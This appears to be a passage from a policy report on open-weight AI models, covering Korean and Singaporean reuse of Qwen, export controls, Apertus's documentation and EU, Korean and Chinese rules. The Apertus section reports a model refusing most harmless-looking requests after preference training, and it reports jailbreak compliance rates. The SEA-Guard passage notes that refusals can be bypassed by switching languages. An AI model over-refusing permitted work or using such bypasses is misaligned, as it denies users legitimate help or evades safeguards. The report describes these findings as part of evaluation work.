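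Government strategy also affects how much published material there is to copy. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk, and notes that such models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Government support may therefore explain both the open releases and the guidance about them, in which case the two would appear together even if neither caused the other.

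The red lines may have come from closed developers' protocols rather than from open models. Well before the Shanghai AI Laboratory's first framework, published company policies already included the idea of setting danger thresholds in advance. The people involved have also met. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee with members from Concordia AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group's scientific meeting took place in May, two months before version 2.0 came out. Any effect of this contact on the wording of the red lines is inferred.

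These explanations are compatible with a role for disclosure, since closed developers could influence others partly because they published their policies. The evidence supports a narrower claim than advocates of open release sometimes make. Public weights were important for the spread of safetensors, but the safety standards drew mostly on published documents, personal contacts and government priorities.

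### Who can afford a seat

Companies can also influence standards by helping to write them. This is ordinary committee work, and standards would be worse without people who understand the technology, but it favours organisations that can pay staff to attend. An expert who gave JTC 21 one day a week from the Commission's first request until the first standard appeared would have spent about 150 days on it, allowing for holidays. That is two thirds of a working year, not counting travel. Alibaba or Google can spare someone for that long, but a university group that publishes a small open model probably can't.

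The drafting lists in Chinese standards show who takes part in writing them. CSAC's *Cybersecurity technology — Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), a standard from a national industry association, names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group and Douyin among its drafters, alongside a police research institute and the Beijing Internet Court. It also names MiniMax, one of at least two companies on the list that publish model weights. However, the standard concerns services for children, and the companies' role in drafting it doesn't show that their open models influenced it.

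The pattern is similar in the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (Global AI Standards Development Report, 2025). The speech-recognition company iFlytek, the carmaker Changan and the phone maker Honor each contributed four people. Another contributor came from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. SESEC also circulates Chinese guidance to European readers. Its *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* includes an English version of TC260's 2025 framework. European committees could learn from the framework this way, though there is no record that JTC 21 has.

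Informal projects are easier to contribute to than formal standards bodies. Anyone can propose a change to the safetensors code without joining a national delegation, although the steering committee decides what to accept. A small developer may therefore have more say over how people store weights than over how they test or document a model.

The EU has begun to address the imbalance. In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up standardisation and giving smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The following month, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards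 for AI* (2026). If JTC 21 published its drafts and the reasons for its choices, researchers who can't attend the meetings could at least check the drafts and reasons against what they have found in open models.

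## Do other countries adopt the standards along with the models?

When developers in one country build on a model from another, the practice of documenting the model and the legal rules behind that practice may spread with it, but they don't have to. A programmer in Seoul can download Qwen without reading its model card, and the download doesn't change Korean law.

### Half of South Korea's new models start from Chinese ones

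The clearest figures on the spread of foreign models come from South Korea. In October 2026 Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, released a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University. Choi examined 1,845 models that Korea-linked accounts had adapted from existing models and published on Hugging Face between January and August. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reports that 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones.

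| Parent model | Developer | Share of the 1,845 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 46.8% |
| Gemma | Google, US | 14.7% |
| Llama | Meta, US | 13.8% |
| EXAONE | LG AI Research, South Korea | 9.3% |
| Kanana | Kakao, South Korea | 2.7% |

The Chinese share rose from 1.2% in 2023 to 22% in 2025. The American share was 79.5% in 2023. Qwen accounts for 864 of the Chinese models and all other Chinese developers together for about 46, so the figures mostly reflect the success of one company.

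The method counts published models rather than how much each is used, so a student's experiment and a bank's chatbot each count once. It leaves out models that companies adapt but don't publish, and any use of ChatGPT or Claude. An industry official quoted in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) said the trend reflected "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work". The data therefore don't fully support Lee's headline, which is about services.

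Price and choice explain much of Qwen's appeal. Alibaba publishes it in many sizes, and it supports 119 languages. The study found that output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top models. Over a full set of tests, however, the Chinese models cost about a quarter as much, probably because they needed more output to finish the same tasks.

The models did not come with good documentation. Industry officials told Lee that the unclear origins of the training data could make it hard for Korean companies to meet strict safety and compliance requirements. In the study's survey of 102 small and medium-sized companies, 67.7% were concerned about how openly Chinese models handle personal data, and 80.2% were concerned about leaks. The concern about leaks applies mainly to Alibaba's online service, not to downloaded copies of Qwen.

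South Korea did not adopt Chinese rules along with the models either. While private developers were taking up Qwen, the government wrote its own rule to limit dependence on models like it. The government has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into its programme for home-grown models, which removed Naver Cloud for reusing part of Qwen and heard the dispute over Solar.

### Singapore builds on several foreign models at once

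SEA-LION is a family of models for South-East Asian languages from AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (November 2025) reported that a new version used Qwen3-32B instead of one of Meta's models. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Its collaboration with AI Singapore added 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, about 0.3% of the original amount. AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation.

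AI Singapore builds on several model families, so "switches" is too strong a word for what it did. In *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* (Thian), AI Singapore's head of partnerships, Mark Pereira, describes a strategy of using several architectures, and the article lists versions of SEA-LION built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a Singapore government page, also names Gemma and Llama beside Qwen. When version 4.5 came out in May 2026, team member Montalan (2026) said it used both Qwen 3.6 and Google's Gemma 4.

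Technical details influence the choice. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer handles the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers do. (Google published this as a customer story, so it was unlikely to include a complaint.)

AI Singapore's model card for the Qwen version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, describes how the team started with a Qwen model of 27 billion weights and trained it to match a Qwen model almost fifteen times larger, using examples in English and seven regional languages. The smaller model learned from the probabilities that the larger one gave to each possible next token, which anyone with the larger model's weights can obtain. This version of SEA-LION therefore got both its starting weights and its training targets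 from Qwen.

The tests were more local. Linguists and native speakers translated and adapted two English test sets so the questions would sound natural in each language. However, an American open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the conversations in one of the test sets.

AI Singapore has also built on Apertus, whose developers publish their data and code. AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) describes a version trained on about 6.4 million further examples. It says the team released the datasets for that training and the evaluation code and data to match the idea of a fully open model. The card for the Qwen version names its training dataset but says only part of the larger collection is public.

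This is the best evidence that developers can adopt a model's documentation practices along with the model, because the same team documented its work more fully when the parent model was fully open. But the evidence is only two model cards, and AI Singapore already published datasets on Hugging Face. The parent model also limits what the team can disclose, since AI Singapore can describe what it added to Qwen but not the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used.

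### The order that took Claude's best models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. For those 19 days, customers abroad had no access to models they may have built products on, and no say in the decision.

Foreign politicians and companies drew the same lesson from it. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that an ability to cut off access overnight would hurt both European customers and the AI companies themselves, according to the legal commentator Zhang Ying's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). In Seoul, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, told reporters on 16 June that any country could cut off access to its AI (DigitalToday, 2026). Kim cited the American order as a reason for South Korea to develop its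 own AI, an argument that also supported his request for more than ten times the government's current support.

A downloaded model does solve the problem the order exposed. The Qwen version of SEA-LION runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and neither Washington nor Beijing can turn off a copy in a Singapore data centre. The protection has limits:

- **New versions:** a developer can stop publishing weights. The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen without them. In South Korea, where one family supplies nearly half of the new models, that matters a great deal.
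- **Licences:** an industry official told Lee that sudden licence changes could disrupt companies that depend on foreign models. A change would normally affect only later versions, because a permissive licence already covers the copies people have.
- **Hardware:** the chips are often American too, and a company that rents them from an American cloud service still depends on US law.

Zhang Ying writes that China is also considering limits on exporting its most advanced models, and quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero as saying that Europe cannot rely on Chinese open-weight models.

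It is harder to show that the order changed what people use. Singapore adopted Qwen seven months before the order. The Chinese share in South Korea was already rising steeply in 2025, and the 2026 figure combines the months before and after the order. Monthly counts would help, and Choi could probably produce them from the same data.

There are examples of European companies using Chinese models, but no comparable count. Zhang Ying, citing the Financial Times, writes that a growing number of companies from Silicon Valley to Europe use Chinese models for some tasks. Siemens has extended its work with Alibaba Cloud to put Qwen into its software for managing industrial products. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, which would be a good reason to move even if the US had taken no action on Anthropic's models.

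### Why a Swiss project fills in EU documents

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its main public AI project, Apertus, publishes documents designed for EU law. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* presents the model as a trustworthy base to build on rather than a rival to the most advanced commercial models. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

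Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, which followed in October, list what the project has published:

- the final weights, intermediate checkpoints, and a copy of the model after each stage of later training
- the code for preparing the data, training the models and testing them
- a list of every training dataset, with its version and licence, all of which anyone can download
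- a charter of the principles that the model should follow, and the method for training the smaller model to follow them

The copies from each stage let outsiders see when a fault appeared. In one test, the researchers gave the smaller model requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. It refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of later training and 81.5% at the end. Most of the rise came in one stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Someone with only the final weights could measure the 81.5% refusal rate but couldn't tell which stage caused it.

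Good documentation does not make Apertus safe. The smaller Apertus model complied with 26.5% of a set of harmful requests, which included some human-written jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a Qwen model of similar size. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability. They tested copies with the refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them before release. They keep the criteria for their manual tests private because these could help an attacker.

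The project has prepared two documents for the EU's rules. The first is a public summary of training content that uses the Commission's template. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) last updated it on 17 July, three days after the models came out. The second covers transparency and copyright, and follows the Code of Practice. Xu and colleagues say that they publish the second voluntarily and that neither is a claim to have met any legal obligation.

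The law itself explains part of this. The summary is probably compulsory for Apertus even though its makers are Swiss, because they offer the model in the EU. The other document probably isn't. By the usual rule for estimating training operations, the larger model took about:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴

Apertus was trained on 17 trillion tokens, 15 trillion for the first version and 2 trillion for the update. That puts its training compute at 71% of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, so with its permissive Apache 2.0 licence it could qualify for the open source exemption. Its makers are still wise not to claim compliance, because users must accept a separate acceptable use policy before they download the model, and a regulator might see that as a restriction that rules out the exemption.

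The project also has its own reasons. EPFL's *Apertus*, which describes the first version, says the developers took account of Swiss data protection and copyright law and of the EU's transparency duties. EPFL hopes openness will help organisations with their own compliance. A company in Germany that builds a product on Apertus will find a familiar EU form more useful than a Swiss one.

Outsiders have rated the summary fairly well. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary itself about 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but only 48 for the clarity of its general information. In this case, developers outside the EU clearly adopted an EU documentation practice, and they say so themselves.

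### Which developers have signed the EU's Code

Chinese models have reached Europe, but their developers have not signed up to its documentation practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. It listed no Chinese developers.

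A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, helps companies meet different duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine and marking artificial images so that software can recognise them. Zhang Ying puts the number of signatories at about 190. They include Meta, which had not signed the general-purpose Code. Lenovo, a computer maker, was the only Chinese company named among them, and the Chinese model developers were again absent.

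A missing signature on the general-purpose Code is weak evidence about what a developer does. The makers of Apertus haven't signed it, yet they publish a document based on it. MiniMax hasn't signed either, but it has at least published a training summary.

Zhang Ying suggests that Chinese developers could provoke export limits at home by promoting their models in Europe, but could draw closer scrutiny from EU regulators by staying outside the codes. This is speculation. A simpler explanation is that developers who qualify for the open source exemption don't need most of the documentation that the Code's transparency chapter organises.

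American companies that sell closed models in Europe have more reason to adopt the practice. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code. The likely motive is access to the European market, which applies in much the same way whether or not a company publishes weights.

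### Similar laws with different wording

The EU can influence foreign developers without any other country changing its laws. Legal borrowing is narrower because it requires another legislature to adopt the rules themselves. South Korea is a good place to look for it because its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, a few months after the EU's AI Act came into force. The Korean act took effect in January 2026. China's measures on generative AI are a useful comparison because they predate both laws.

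| | EU's AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must describe the training data | Providers of general-purpose models | Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| What they must provide | A "sufficiently detailed summary", open to everyone | An overview, as part of explaining the system's results, where technically feasible | An account of the data's source, amount and labelling, during an official inspection |
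| Training operations that bring extra duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No such threshold |
| Exemption for open source models | Yes, from some of the documentation | None | None |

South Korea's category of "high-impact" AI looks a lot like the EU's "high-risk" systems, and the EU's came early enough for South Korea to have borrowed it. The documentation duties are less alike, since the EU places them on whoever supplies the underlying model, while South Korea places them on businesses that provide or use AI for sensitive purposes. South Korea's threshold is the one a US executive order used in 2023 and California later adopted.

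South Korea's law also has no open source exemption. The same duties apply to a Korean hospital system whether it runs on Qwen or a closed model, though the training data may be harder to describe with Qwen. The two laws are similar in how they sort AI by risk, which has little to do with open models.

China's measures predate the final text of the EU's AI Act, so they could not have copied it, but they call for many of the same facts about training data. Regulators in any country who want to know how a developer built a model will ask about its data.

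### Do a model's values travel with it?

A country that adopts a foreign model may import some of the developer's values, even if it keeps its own laws. Tjhi says that most of the world's language models come from the American West Coast and China and "reflect those worldviews". CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English. A country that adopts such a model might unintentionally spread the developer's views.

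Traits can also pass between models without anyone copying weights. Apertus 1.5 sometimes tells users that another company made it, especially in less common languages. The first version did not do this. Xu and colleagues checked the data for the later stages of training and found no other company's identity in it. They suspect the habit came from text written by other models, either on web pages or in published examples of reasoning. A wrong name is a minor fault, but political habits might spread the same way and would be harder to notice.

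But people who adapt a model can change a good deal. AI Singapore has built a separate filter, SEA-Guard, because developers mostly train global models to refuse harmful requests in English, and users can sometimes get past those refusals by asking in another language. Pereira told Thian that the filter is trained to recognise toxicity and self-harm from a South-East Asian point of view, and that some values in the region differ from those of the large technology companies. Apertus's charter makes such changes easier to plan, because anyone who disagrees with a principle can find it in writing and retrain the model.

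The evidence that countries keep local control is stronger for their rules than for what is inside the weights. South Korea decided for itself which models deserve public money, and AI Singapore chose its own tests and filter. But training a model on Tamil or Thai doesn't remove what it learned earlier. The card for the Qwen version of SEA-LION lists tests of translation, reasoning, toxicity and cultural knowledge, and none of political censorship. It also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to its users.

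Outsiders could test how much of Qwen's behaviour remains in SEA-LION, because the weights of both models are public. They could ask both models the same politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese and the seven regional languages, then compare the answers. The comparison would show whether AI Singapore's own training changed Qwen's political answers as well as its vocabulary.
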